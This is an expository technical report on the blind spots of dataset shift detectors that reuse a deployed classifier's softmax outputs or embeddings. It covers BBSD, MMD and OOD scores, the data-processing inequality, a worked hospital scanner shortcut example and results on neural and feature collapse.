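# Blind spots of dataset shift detectors that reuse the monitored model's own representations

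## How a deployed model is used to watch its own inputs

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, if a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, or winter brings more pneumonia, a model that did well in testing may make more mistakes. A shift detector is a program that compares old data with new and raises an alarm when the two differ. Many shift detectors compare numbers that the deployed model (the monitored model) has already computed from the inputs, rather than the inputs themselves.

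The direct way to check a model is to compare its predictions with the true labels, but these tend to arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will not renew. The service can't check a prediction until the renewal date has passed. In other fields, someone has to pay for the labels, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes labeled data from deployed models as often scarce and costly.

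So most monitoring doesn't use labels. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a set of monitoring functions compares a buffer of inputs that represents normal conditions with a buffer of the latest *n* inputs. For medical images, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) recommends a small reference set that represents the data on which the hospital validated its model, and a batch of recent images collected over a rolling time window. The reference set should exclude examples the model was trained on. Networks are usually more confident about their training examples than about new ones, so a comparison with training data could show a difference even when the inputs had not changed.

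### Kinds of shift

Write *x* for an input, *y* for its label, *p* for the reference distribution and *q* for the recent one.

In covariate shift, the input distribution changes from *p*(*x*) to *q*(*x*), while the relation between input and label, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. The standard medical example is a new scanner that gives every chest X-ray a slightly different contrast. Roschewitz and colleagues also count changes in the patient mix, such as a lower share of women, as covariate shift.

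In label shift, the class frequencies *p*(*y*) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, *p*(*x*|*y*), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia model trained in August on patients of whom 0.1% have the disease. In January the same model, unchanged, predicts pneumonia for 5% of the week's patients. Sick people look the same on an X-ray as before, but there are more of them. Medical papers call this prevalence shift. Label shift generally changes *p*(*y*|*x*) as well. If the only input were whether the patient coughs, a cough would be weak evidence of pneumonia in August and much stronger evidence during an epidemic.

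Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. For example, a rival of the streaming service might halve its price, and subscribers whose listening habits once predicted renewal might then leave without changing those habits. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, no comparison of unlabeled inputs can reveal this drift, whatever representation the detector uses. Real changes often combine all three kinds of shift, and an alarm about the inputs does not by itself identify which kind caused it.

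### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they did, or *p*(*x*) = *q*(*x*). The test computes a statistic, a single number that tends to grow as the batches differ more. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. When the p-value falls below a chosen level, usually 0.05, the detector raises an alarm.

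That level fixes the false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm when there is no shift. At five percent, a hospital that ran one independent test a week would get two or three false alarms a year. Power is the probability of an alarm when a shift is present. It depends on the size of the shift, the number of examples and the representation, which matters most for this report. The representation is the function of the input on which the test runs, and it can be anything from raw pixels to a model's predictions. Researchers estimate both rates by repeating the test. Roschewitz and colleagues, for instance, draw 200 random batches for every setting and count the alarms.

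**Output-based detectors** compare the monitored model's predictions on old and new data. The standard one is black box shift detection (BBSD), which Lipton and colleagues designed for label shift. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" for 90% of sick patients and 2% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients are sick, it gives that answer for 10.8% of all patients (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9). If 30% are sick, it does so for 28.4%. Under label shift, the inputs within each class do not change, so the 90% and 2% stay fixed and any change in the distribution of predictions must come from a change in the class frequencies. With more classes, the distribution of predictions equals the model's confusion matrix (how often it gives each answer for each true class) multiplied by the vector of class frequencies. If the matrix is invertible and the new data contain no class absent from the old, the distribution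 of predictions changes if and only if the class frequencies change.

BBSD's guarantee covers only label shift. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) nevertheless tested it on many kinds of shift in *Failing Loudly*, a comparison of many detectors. Roschewitz and colleagues use their version, which takes softmax outputs, on medical images.

1. Run the monitored model on the reference set and on the recent batch. For each input, keep the softmax vector, a list of *C* probabilities, one per class, that sum to one.
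2. For each class separately, compare the probabilities in the two batches with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Its statistic is *Z* = max over *z* of |*F*ref(*z*) − *F*new(*z*)|, where *F*(*z*) is the share of inputs whose probability for that class is at most *z*. If 90% of the old X-rays got a pneumonia probability of at most 0.1, and only 70% of the new ones did, the gap at that point is 0.2. The KS statistic is the largest such gap anywhere on the scale, so it responds to a change in the spread or shape of the probabilities as well as in their average.
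3. Combine the *C* p-values with the Bonferroni correction: raise an alarm only if the smallest is below 0.05/*C*.

The Bonferroni correction is needed because ten tests at 5% would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of runs if they were independent. With ten classes, each test must therefore reach a p-value of 0.005. The *C* probabilities in a softmax vector are far from independent, since one can rise only if others fall, but the correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% under any dependence, though it reduces power. A cruder variant keeps only the predicted class of each input and compares the counts with a chi-squared test.

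**Embedding-based detectors** use the activations in the last layer before the outputs. This vector of activations, called an embedding, has 2,048 numbers in the common image network ResNet-50 and contains more detail than a few class probabilities. These detectors usually compare two sets of embeddings using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

MMD needs a measure of similarity between two vectors, called a kernel. Rabanser and colleagues use κ(*z*, *z*′) = exp(−‖*z* − *z*′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical vectors and sinks towards 0 as they move apart; σ sets the scale and equals the median distance between points in the pooled data. The squared statistic is then

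MMD² = (average κ between pairs of old embeddings) + (average κ between pairs of new embeddings) − 2 × (average κ between an old and a new embedding).

If both batches come from one distribution, an old embedding is on average as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the three terms of MMD² roughly cancel. If the new embeddings have moved or spread out, the average similarity across the batches drops below the average similarity within them, and MMD² rises. MMD² can also detect a change in how coordinates vary together, which a set of one-dimensional KS tests can miss.

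The detector computes the p-value with a permutation test. It pools the embeddings, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes MMD². It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD² at least as large as the real one. The splits must keep related samples together. In a mammography collection where each exam has four images, Roschewitz and colleagues shuffle whole exams, because shuffling the images separately would inflate the false-alarm rate. They also compress the embeddings to 32 dimensions before the test.

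Some embedding-based methods can work without a full batch. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) searches a stream for the point that best separates the means of earlier and later embeddings, then fits a simple classifier to that split. The paper recommends working in embedding space when users have little idea what kind of shift to expect.

### Scoring one input at a time

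Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores each input individually for how unlike the training data it is and flags scores beyond a threshold. This works well for an occasional odd image, such as a chest X-ray sent to a model for tissue slides, but it can miss changes in the mix of inputs. If the share of women among a hospital's patients falls from 44% to 25%, every X-ray may still look normal, so the change is hard to detect without comparing batches.

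Four scores recur in the literature, all of them computed from the monitored model.

- *Maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the model's confidence in its preferred class. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input, so 1 − MSP serves as the OOD score.
- The *energy score* uses the logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities: *E*(*x*) = −log Σ exp(logit of class *c*), summed over the classes. Logits of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 13 and 11, but their energies differ by 10. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed the score after finding that softmax confidence clusters at high values for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. Higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input.
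- *Mahalanobis distance* is the distance from an embedding to the closest class average, with each direction rescaled by how much the training embeddings vary along it. A small departure in a direction where they hardly vary counts for a lot.
- The *nearest-neighbour score* (kNN) is the distance from an embedding to its *k*-th closest training embedding.

Two measures, FPR@95 and AUROC, summarize how well a score separates unfamiliar (OOD) inputs from familiar ones, and both require choosing which class is "positive". *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) also counts a wrongly flagged familiar input as a false positive. Some other papers treat familiar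 inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 values are not comparable with these. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

### Representations that do not come from the model

A detector can also work without the monitored model. The simplest method is to test the raw input, with a KS test on every pixel or one MMD test on whole images. Rabanser and colleagues compared this with several ways of shrinking the input first. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training data vary most and keeps the leading ones; 32 of them hold roughly 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 numbers per image. Random projection multiplies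 the input by a random matrix and needs no fitting. An autoencoder uses one network to compress the input into a short code and another to rebuild the input from it, and the detector runs on the code. The comparison also included an autoencoder with random, untrained weights.

A self-supervised encoder learns from inputs without task labels. In SimCLR, which Roschewitz and colleagues use, the network learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and different vectors to different images. Because training uses no diagnoses, the vectors are not specific to one diagnostic task. The training images may be the same kind of scan that the monitored model receives, or everyday photographs.

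The domain classifier instead learns what to compare from the shift itself. It is trained on half of the old data and half of the new data to tell the two apart, then tested on the remaining halves. With equal numbers of old and new examples and no shift, it should be right about half the time, and a binomial test checks whether its accuracy is better than chance. Every new batch requires a new classifier, which Roschewitz and colleagues consider highly impractical for continuous monitoring.

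### Why teams reuse the model

The most obvious reason to reuse the monitored model is that it already has to process each input, so obtaining its outputs and embeddings takes almost no extra computation. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a classifier can "double as a shift detector", even if it was built long ago without monitoring in mind. Recent work still takes this approach. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) study classifiers of aerial images with drones in mind, where computing power is limited. They pass the vectors from just before each classifier's final layer to three open-source monitoring libraries to test windows of 16, 32 or 64 images and to score individual images.

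Testing the model's outputs instead of its raw inputs also has a statistical advantage, because two-sample tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and a Bonferroni correction over all of them requires a p-value below about 0.00006, compared with 0.005 for the ten outputs of a digit classifier. Lipton and colleagues found that their test for label shift gained power with further training of the classifier.

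The third reason is that data often change in harmless ways, and a detector that runs on the model's own features should respond most to changes that affect the model's predictions and least to, say, a new border around the image. But Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that any such compression of the inputs maps many different inputs to the same output, so one can easily construct shifts it would hide. They speculated that these shifts would be exceedingly unlikely outside deliberate attacks. Roschewitz and colleagues are less comfortable with using the task model's features, which they expect to be heavily skewed towards whatever the task requires.

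A detector that reuses the monitored model can pick up a change in the inputs only if the change alters the model's outputs or embeddings. Training does little to make the model encode features that did not help it predict its training labels. If the model fails to encode a feature it should have used, its predictions can go wrong without the detector raising an alarm.

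## What a detector cannot see through the model's representation

Let *Z* = *f*(*X*) be a detector's representation of an input *X*, such as the monitored model's softmax vector, embedding or predicted class. Many inputs can share one value of *Z*. If a shift only moves probability among inputs with the same *Z*, the distribution of *Z* does not change, so a test on *Z* cannot detect the shift.

### The data-processing inequality

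The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. If women made up 44% of a hospital's patients last year and 25% this month, the event "the patient is a woman" puts the distance at 0.19 or more. For discrete data an equivalent formula is

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|,

with the sum running over all possible inputs. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input.

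Replacing *X* by *Z* cannot increase this distance. Every event about *Z* is also an event about *X*: "the model predicts pneumonia" means the same as "the X-ray is one of those for which the model predicts pneumonia". The distance on *Z* is therefore the largest gap over a smaller collection of events, so

TV(*p*, *q*) on *Z* ≤ TV(*p*, *q*) on *X*.

This is one form of the data-processing inequality. *Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) proves a more general version with a similar argument about decisions. Anyone who holds the original data can process it and then follow any rule designed for the processed data, so processing never makes a new decision rule available. A lemma in *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* (2020) shows that the inequality also holds for a random *f*, such as a network that switches off random units as it runs.

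A small distance on *Z* limits the power of every test on *Z*. Call the distance *t*. One can draw an old value and a new value as a pair, each with its correct distribution, so that the two differ with probability only *t*. In a batch of *n* independent inputs, all *n* pairs match with probability (1 − *t*)ⁿ, and when they all match, a test must give the same answer for the old values as for the new. Hence

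power ≤ false-alarm rate + 1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ.

With *t* = 0.0001 and a batch of 500, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most about 10% power. With *t* = 0, its power is exactly 5% at any batch size, so the detector raises an alarm as often with the shift as without it. Replacing the KS test with MMD, or with a domain classifier trained on *Z*, does not change this.

The same inequality applies to successive representations inside one network. The model computes its embedding from the input, its softmax vector from the embedding and its predicted class from the softmax vector, and the distance between old and new data cannot grow at any of these steps. It can shrink a lot between the embedding and the softmax vector. In a ResNet-50 with ten classes, the last layer turns 2,048 numbers into ten logits, and the softmax probabilities depend only on the nine independent differences between those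 logits. An embedding can therefore move in at least 2,039 independent directions without changing any probability.

This ranking applies to the best possible test on each representation, but a particular test on a limited batch may well do better after compression. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) study a classifier that estimates two class averages from training data and assigns each point to the nearer one. They prove that for any finite training set, some linear compression lowers its error. If the class averages are two standard deviations apart and each class has 50 training examples, their formula shows the error falling from about 38% to 24% when the data is compressed from 1,000 dimensions to 100. The best possible classifier would have an error of 16%.

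Telling old data from new is also a two-class problem, so compression can help a shift detector in the same way. But the compression in the proof keeps the full distance between the two class averages, whereas a monitored model's embedding keeps the difference between old and new data only if it encodes the features that changed.

### A model that relies on a shortcut

Suppose each X-ray has two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). The core feature *C* is a sign of pneumonia, and the label *Y* always equals *C*. The shortcut feature *S* is a mark left by a portable scanner. In the old data, each feature is present in half the images, and the two agree in 95% of them because the hospital mostly uses the portable scanner for its sickest patients. The model has learned to use *S* as its prediction of *Y*, so it is right 95% of the time.

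Then the hospital starts using the portable scanner for a random half of all patients, and agreement falls to 50%. The table gives the probability of each combination of features. It also includes a second shift, in which pneumonia becomes rarer as well.

| | Old data | Agreement lost | Pneumonia rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = 1, *C* = 1 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| *S* = 1, *C* = 0 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
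| *S* = 0, *C* = 1 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| *S* = 0, *C* = 0 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Share of positive predictions | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| Distance from old data on (*S*, *C*) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Distance from old data on outputs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When agreement disappears, the model's accuracy falls to chance, but it still predicts pneumonia for half the patients. Its softmax probabilities don't reveal the change either. A model that was calibrated on the old data still gives its preferred class a probability of 95% on every image. If the embedding encodes only *S*, the usual OOD scores also keep their old distributions.

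A detector that uses both features together can detect the shift from only 20 images. Among 20 old images, *S* and *C* agree in about 19. If the detector raises an alarm when they agree in 16 or fewer, it has a false-alarm rate of 1.6% and a power above 99%.

Even with access to the raw input, a monitor that tests *S* and *C* separately misses the shift as completely as the output-based detector does, because each feature is present in half the images both before and after the shift. Only the way the features occur together has changed, so the monitor needs a joint test such as MMD, but joint tests on many raw features have statistical drawbacks of their own.

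In the second shift, pneumonia becomes rarer and the hospital uses the portable scanner for more healthy patients. The mark still appears on half the images. Pneumonia is present in 35% of the images with the mark and 5% of those without it, so its overall frequency falls from 50% to 20%. The model is right on 35% of the marked images and 95% of the unmarked ones, or 65% overall. Its outputs again stay the same, but now a test on *C* alone can detect the shift. The fall of 0.30 in the frequency of *C* accounts for the whole distance between the old and new data.

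Suppose the hospital's software adds a white border to 90% of images, up from 10%. The border is unrelated to the scanner or the disease, and the model ignores it. The distance on raw inputs is 0.80, larger than for either harmful shift, but accuracy stays at 95%, so the hospital wants no alarm. An output-based detector behaves identically in all three cases, so when it raises no alarm, the hospital cannot tell whether the ignored change was a harmless border or the loss of the only feature that made the predictions right. A detector on whole raw images could respond more strongly to the border than to the loss of agreement.

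Under covariate shift, accuracy cannot fall by more than the distance between the old and new distributions of raw inputs. Whether a prediction is correct depends on the input and label together, so the fall is at most the distance between the old and new joint distributions. That distance equals the distance between the input distributions because the relation between input and label stays fixed. Both harmful shifts reach this limit, with falls of 0.45 and 0.30. The distance on *Z* was zero for both shifts, so it provides no such limit.

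### How covariate shift becomes concept drift

In all three examples the label equals *C* before and after the shift, so *p*(*y*|*x*) never changes and the shift is a pure covariate shift. The relation between the label and *Z* can change all the same. For a given value *z*,

*p*(*y*|*z*) = Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) *p*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*x*),

where both sums run over the inputs with *f*(*x*) = *z*. This is an average of *p*(*y*|*x*) over all the inputs that share a *Z*, weighted by how common each one is. A covariate shift changes the weights, and that can change the average. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, draw the consequence that covariate shift in *X* need not be covariate shift in *Z*.

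In the example, *Z* is the scanner mark. Among images with the mark, the share with pneumonia is 95% in the old data, 50% after the agreement disappears, and 35% when pneumonia becomes rarer. In terms of *Z* alone, this is concept drift. The distribution of *Z* has not changed, so comparing unlabeled values of *Z* cannot reveal the drift, although comparing the original inputs could.

No covariate shift can change the average if all inputs that share a *Z* have the same *p*(*y*|*x*), which means that the model has kept everything in the input that bears on the label. An invertible *f*, the condition that Johansson and colleagues give, meets this requirement because no two inputs share a *Z*. The scanner model has lost information about pneumonia, but adding white borders at random is still harmless because it doesn't change the proportion of sick patients among images with the same mark.

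In domain adaptation, researchers train a network so that its embeddings of data from two sources have the same distribution, hoping that a classifier trained on one source will work on the other. Johansson and colleagues constructed a case in which this fails as badly as possible. Each input is a point in a square centred on zero, and its label depends on whether it lies in the upper half. The old points lie only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the new points only in the other two. Each coordinate alone is enough to classify the old data perfectly, and each has the same distribution in both data sets. A classifier that uses the vertical coordinate stays perfect on the new data, but one that uses the horizontal coordinate gets every new point wrong. The labeled old data and unlabeled new data are not enough to determine which classifier is right.

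Their bound on the error for new data has three terms:

- the old error, reweighted to match the new distribution of *Z*;
- a penalty for new data that fall where old values of *Z* were rare;
- the extra error that comes from a change in *p*(*y*|*z*).

One can estimate the first two terms without new labels, but not the third. In the scanner example, the first term is 0.05 and the second is zero. The third is 0.45 when agreement disappears and 0.30 when pneumonia becomes rarer, so in both cases the entire loss of accuracy is in the term that requires new labels to estimate.

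Unchanged outputs can even be a bad sign when the true rate of disease has changed. The gap between a model's rate of positive predictions and the true rate of disease cannot exceed the model's error rate. If the true rate falls from 50% to 20% while the prediction rate stays the same, the old and new error rates must therefore add up to at least 30%. In the example, they add up to 40%. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) proves a related bound for any classifier built on a representation whose distribution stays the same while class frequencies change. A hospital that knows from laboratory tests that pneumonia has become much rarer has reason to worry if its model's outputs have not changed.

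### When a change in the outputs is guaranteed

The scanner example also shows a limit of the guarantee that Lipton and colleagues proved for BBSD. The guarantee assumes label shift, no new classes and an invertible confusion matrix. With two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever the model predicts pneumonia at different rates for sick and healthy patients.

BBSD can therefore detect label shift even when the model is inaccurate or does not use the core feature. The scanner model predicts pneumonia for 95% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. If pneumonia fell from 50% to 20% of patients and nothing changed within either class, the model's positive predictions would fall from 50% to 23%, a change BBSD would easily detect.

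When pneumonia becomes rarer in the scanner example, positive predictions stay at 50% because the label-shift assumption fails. The share of patients with the scanner mark has risen from 5% to about 41% among the healthy and fallen from 95% to 87.5% among the sick. The extra positive predictions among the healthy exactly offset the drop among the sick. The other two assumptions still hold, since both classes were in the old data and the old confusion matrix is invertible. Lipton and colleagues also estimate the new class frequencies from the model's outputs, but here their method would still give a pneumonia rate of 50%.

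The loss of agreement also breaks the label-shift assumption, but it leaves the class frequencies at 50%. BBSD was designed to detect changes in class frequencies, so it correctly raises no alarm, but this does not mean that the model still works.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a check on the label-shift assumption. The check reweights the old data by the estimated change in class frequencies, then uses a kernel test to compare the result with the new data in some feature space. Whether the check can work depends on that feature space. When pneumonia falls to 20%, the method estimates no change in class frequencies, so all the weights equal one and the check becomes an ordinary comparison of old and new features. The data pass if those features are embeddings that encode only the scanner mark, but fail, given enough images, if the features include *C*.

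Outside label shift, Lipton and colleagues prove only that if the input distribution has not changed, the output distribution has not changed either. They note that the converse is false in general. A difference in the outputs beyond what chance would produce is therefore good evidence that the inputs have changed, but the lack of a difference is much weaker evidence that they haven't.

### Exact and approximate blindness

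The scanner example requires two exact coincidences. The model must encode nothing about *C*, and the mark must appear on exactly half the images both before and after the shift. Rabanser and colleagues were considering exact coincidences when they guessed that such shifts would almost never happen without an attacker. But a detector with a limited batch can miss a shift even when the coincidence is only approximate.

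Suppose agreement falls to 50% as before, and the mark now appears on 52% of images instead of 50%. The distance on the outputs is then 0.02. A test on the predicted class would need about 9,800 images in each batch to detect this difference with 80% power, even though accuracy has fallen by 45 percentage points. A test that counts agreements between *S* and *C* would still need only about 20 images.

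The other coincidence, a feature that leaves no trace in the embedding, may be rare in real networks. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, are injective with probability one, meaning that two different prompts never produce exactly the same final vector.

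The proof has three steps.

1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a very smooth ("real-analytic") function of the network's parameters. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values with no volume.
2. For each pair of prompts, some choice of parameters makes the two vectors differ. The function is therefore not zero everywhere, and a random starting point avoids its zeros with probability one.
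3. Gradient descent, run for any finite number of steps of ordinary size, does not squeeze the random parameters onto those zeros, so the property survives training.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in six language models and found no pair with identical vectors. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while their threshold for a collision was 0.000001.

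*Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) repeatedly uses the fact that a one-to-one map preserves total variation distance. Under such a map, every event about *X* is also an event about *Z*. So for the models that the theorem covers, any change in the distribution of prompts also changes the distribution of final vectors, and no such change is completely invisible at that layer. The theorem does not settle the matter for image classifiers, because it requires smooth activation functions and inputs made of discrete symbols. A ResNet-50, for example, uses units that return zero for every negative input. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

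Even a one-to-one representation can leave a detector with almost no power. Suppose that the scanner model's output is now

*Z* = *S* + 0.01 × *C* + *r*,

where *r* adds up small, unrelated contributions from the rest of the image and varies in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. There are finitely many possible images, and if no two give exactly the same number, the map is one-to-one. When agreement falls to 50%, the distance on *Z* is therefore 0.45, as large as on the inputs. But someone would have to know which tiny differences in *Z* come from *C* to make use of it. A KS test doesn't know this. The shift raises the average of *Z* by 0.0045 among images without the mark and lowers it by the same amount among images with it. The largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is about 0.009, and the test would need roughly 46,000 images in each batch before a gap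 of that size reached its alarm threshold.

Even when a language model maps each input to a different representation, it can be hard to reconstruct the input from that representation. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) notes that practically every model in use is one-to-one on a finite data set, and measures how much of the input can be reconstructed in practice. He froze small networks and, for each one, trained a second network to rebuild passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the final embedding. The second network recovered 33.5% of the tokens from a transformer trained as an autoencoder, to reproduce its input, but only 5.0% from transformers trained to predict the next token, hardly more than the 4.7% it recovered from an untrained transformer.

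This is compatible with the result of Nikolaou and colleagues, whose algorithm recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error. Their algorithm uses the hidden vectors at every position in the text and works out one token at a time, whereas Badger's second network received only the vector at the last position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that vector alone to future work. Badger's figures are also a minimum, since a larger network with more training might recover more. Still, he allowed up to about 24 hours of training on an H100, a data-centre processor, to learn how to read the embeddings, which is far more than a shift detector has when it applies a general-purpose test to a few hundred embeddings.

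## How much unused information trained networks keep

Researchers who have looked inside trained networks find that embeddings keep much of the information that does not help to predict the labels, contrary to several theoretical arguments that supervised training removes it. This information often survives as variation so faint that a general-purpose test would miss it.

### Why training might remove a feature

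In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues illustrate the argument with a linear model. There are two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and each input is *x* = *y*·*a* + *s*. The vector *a* is the direction in which the classes differ, and *s* is everything else in the image, which is unrelated to the label. The model computes a representation *z* = *Ax* and predicts from *w*·*z*. Training minimizes

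average of log(1 + exp(−*y* *w*·*Ax*)) + (λ/2)(‖*w*‖² + ‖*A*‖²).

The first term is the usual logistic loss. The second, weight decay, penalizes every weight. Weights in *A* that respond to directions orthogonal to *a* increase the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best *A* has none. If the inputs later shift by some δ orthogonal to *a*, then *A*δ = 0 and *z* does not change.

The argument requires one more assumption, because a feature can be unrelated to the label and still be useful. Suppose brightness varies between X-rays but adds the same amount to the lung and to an empty corner within each one. The corner alone contains no information about disease, but subtracting its value from the lung's removes the brightness variation and leaves a cleaner signal. A well-trained model would therefore keep information about the corner.

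A model can't learn from a feature that never varies in its training data. If no training image has a white border, the loss has no gradient for weights that respond only to borders, so only weight decay changes them, shrinking them a little at each step. Without weight decay, they would keep their starting values, and an image with a border would change *z*. A convolutional network also applies the same filters to every part of the image, so a border can activate filters that training shaped for other purposes.

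### Neural collapse and feature collapse

In deep classifiers the embeddings can contract much further. Papyan and colleagues, whose work Yang and colleagues build on, showed that as training converges, the embeddings of each class shrink towards their average. The class averages become equally far apart, like the corners of a triangle for three classes or a tetrahedron for four, and the last layer's weights line up with them. Together, these changes are called neural collapse. When the collapse is exact, the embeddings of all the training images in a six-class model sit at six points that span five dimensions, even if the embedding space has 2,048.

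Neural collapse describes how a network represents training images, but a shift detector also depends on where the network maps unfamiliar ones. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) study feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar images to the same place as familiar ones. Their models put a Gaussian process, a predictor that becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data, on top of a network's embeddings. Because the Gaussian process measures distance between embeddings, an unfamiliar image that lands on a familiar embedding gets a confident prediction.

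They demonstrate this with two clusters of points on a plane, one per class, and a grid of unrelated points around them. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line and placed a point far from both clusters on top of one of them. Part of the cause is the training objective for these models, which includes a penalty that training can reduce by moving embeddings closer together. This penalty is the log-determinant of the matrix of similarities between training points. An ordinary softmax classifier has no such term, so this explanation does not directly apply to it.

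### The domain feature collapse theorem

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues set out to prove that ordinary classifiers must lose this kind of information too. They divide the input into class features *x*y, which determine the label, and domain features *x*d, which identify the kind of image, such as an X-ray or a satellite photograph. The two parts are independent, and all training images come from one domain. The theorem assumes that training minimizes

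*I*(*x*; *z*) − β *I*(*z*; *y*).

*I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets the balance between the two terms. This objective, the information bottleneck, favors representations that predict the label and penalizes all the information they retain about the input. Yang and colleagues prove that if *z* minimizes this objective while keeping all the input's information about the label, then *I*(*x*d; *z*) = 0.

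The proof has four steps.

1. Since *z* is a function of *x*, *I*(*x*; *z*) equals the entropy *H*(*z*), the average number of bits needed to describe *z*.
2. Every *z* that keeps all the label information has the same *I*(*z*; *y*), so the objective ranks these representations by *H*(*z*) alone.
3. The smallest possible *H*(*z*) is *I*(*x*; *y*), and a *z* computed from the class features alone can reach it.
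4. A *z* that depends on the domain features either loses label information or needs more bits, so it cannot be a minimum.

For a pneumonia model with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the minimum is a single bit that gives the diagnosis.

Ordinary training does not minimize this objective. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, rewards information about the label but has no term that penalizes other information. Yang and colleagues accept that large, weakly regularized networks may not reach the minimum, but argue that some compression always occurs. The amount of compression is disputed. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) note that other researchers had questioned an earlier claim that deep networks generally compress away irrelevant information.

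The independence assumption is also strong. A scanner's contrast affects how a lesion looks, so the features that identify the scanner overlap with those that identify the disease. When a model relies on a shortcut, the feature it ignores determines the label, so that feature is not a domain feature and the theorem does not apply to it.

Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the training distribution. A feature that is constant there has zero mutual information with everything, including the raw image. The appendix sets aside variables with zero entropy, although the domain label in a single-domain training set is such a variable. For example, a representation could equal the class on every X-ray and 100 on any other kind of image. It satisfies the theorem on a training set of X-rays, where it never takes the value 100, yet it would detect every satellite photograph. The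 objective does not favour this representation over one that lacks the special value, so the theorem does not determine which of them a network will learn.

Yang and colleagues connect the theory to their experiments through Fano's inequality, which relates mutual information to the error rate of any prediction. If half the inputs come from the training domain and half from elsewhere, an embedding that separates them with error rate *e* must contain at least

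1 − *H*b(*e*) bits

about the domain, where *H*b(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). An error rate of 5% therefore proves that the embedding holds at least 0.71 bits. An error rate of 50% proves nothing, because the information may be there and the score may fail to use it. In one passage Yang and colleagues treat poor detection as a sign of low information, but their discussion concedes that the embedding might hold a lot of domain information that the detector uses badly. Their own results contain a likely example: on one network for kidney tissue, the FPR@95 for images from other domains was 3.8% with the Mahalanobis distance and 31.6% with the nearest-neighbour score.

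### Measuring the collapse

*Beyond the Class Subspace* replaces the claim of zero information with a geometric one, which Yang and colleagues call domain-sensitivity collapse. They split the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which describes how much they vary in every direction, into two parts:

Σ = Σbetween + Σwithin.

Σbetween describes how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and Σwithin describes how the images of each class scatter around their own average. With *C* classes, the averages differ in at most *C* − 1 directions, so if the scatter within classes is small, nearly all the variance lies in the "class subspace" spanned by these directions.

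Effective rank measures roughly how many directions share the variance. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the variance along the *i*-th principal direction, the effective rank is exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ). Six directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 6. The measure gives little weight to directions with low variance. If one direction has 90% of the variance and a hundred others have 0.1% each, the effective rank is about 2.2.

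Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each of eight single-domain data sets, starting from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

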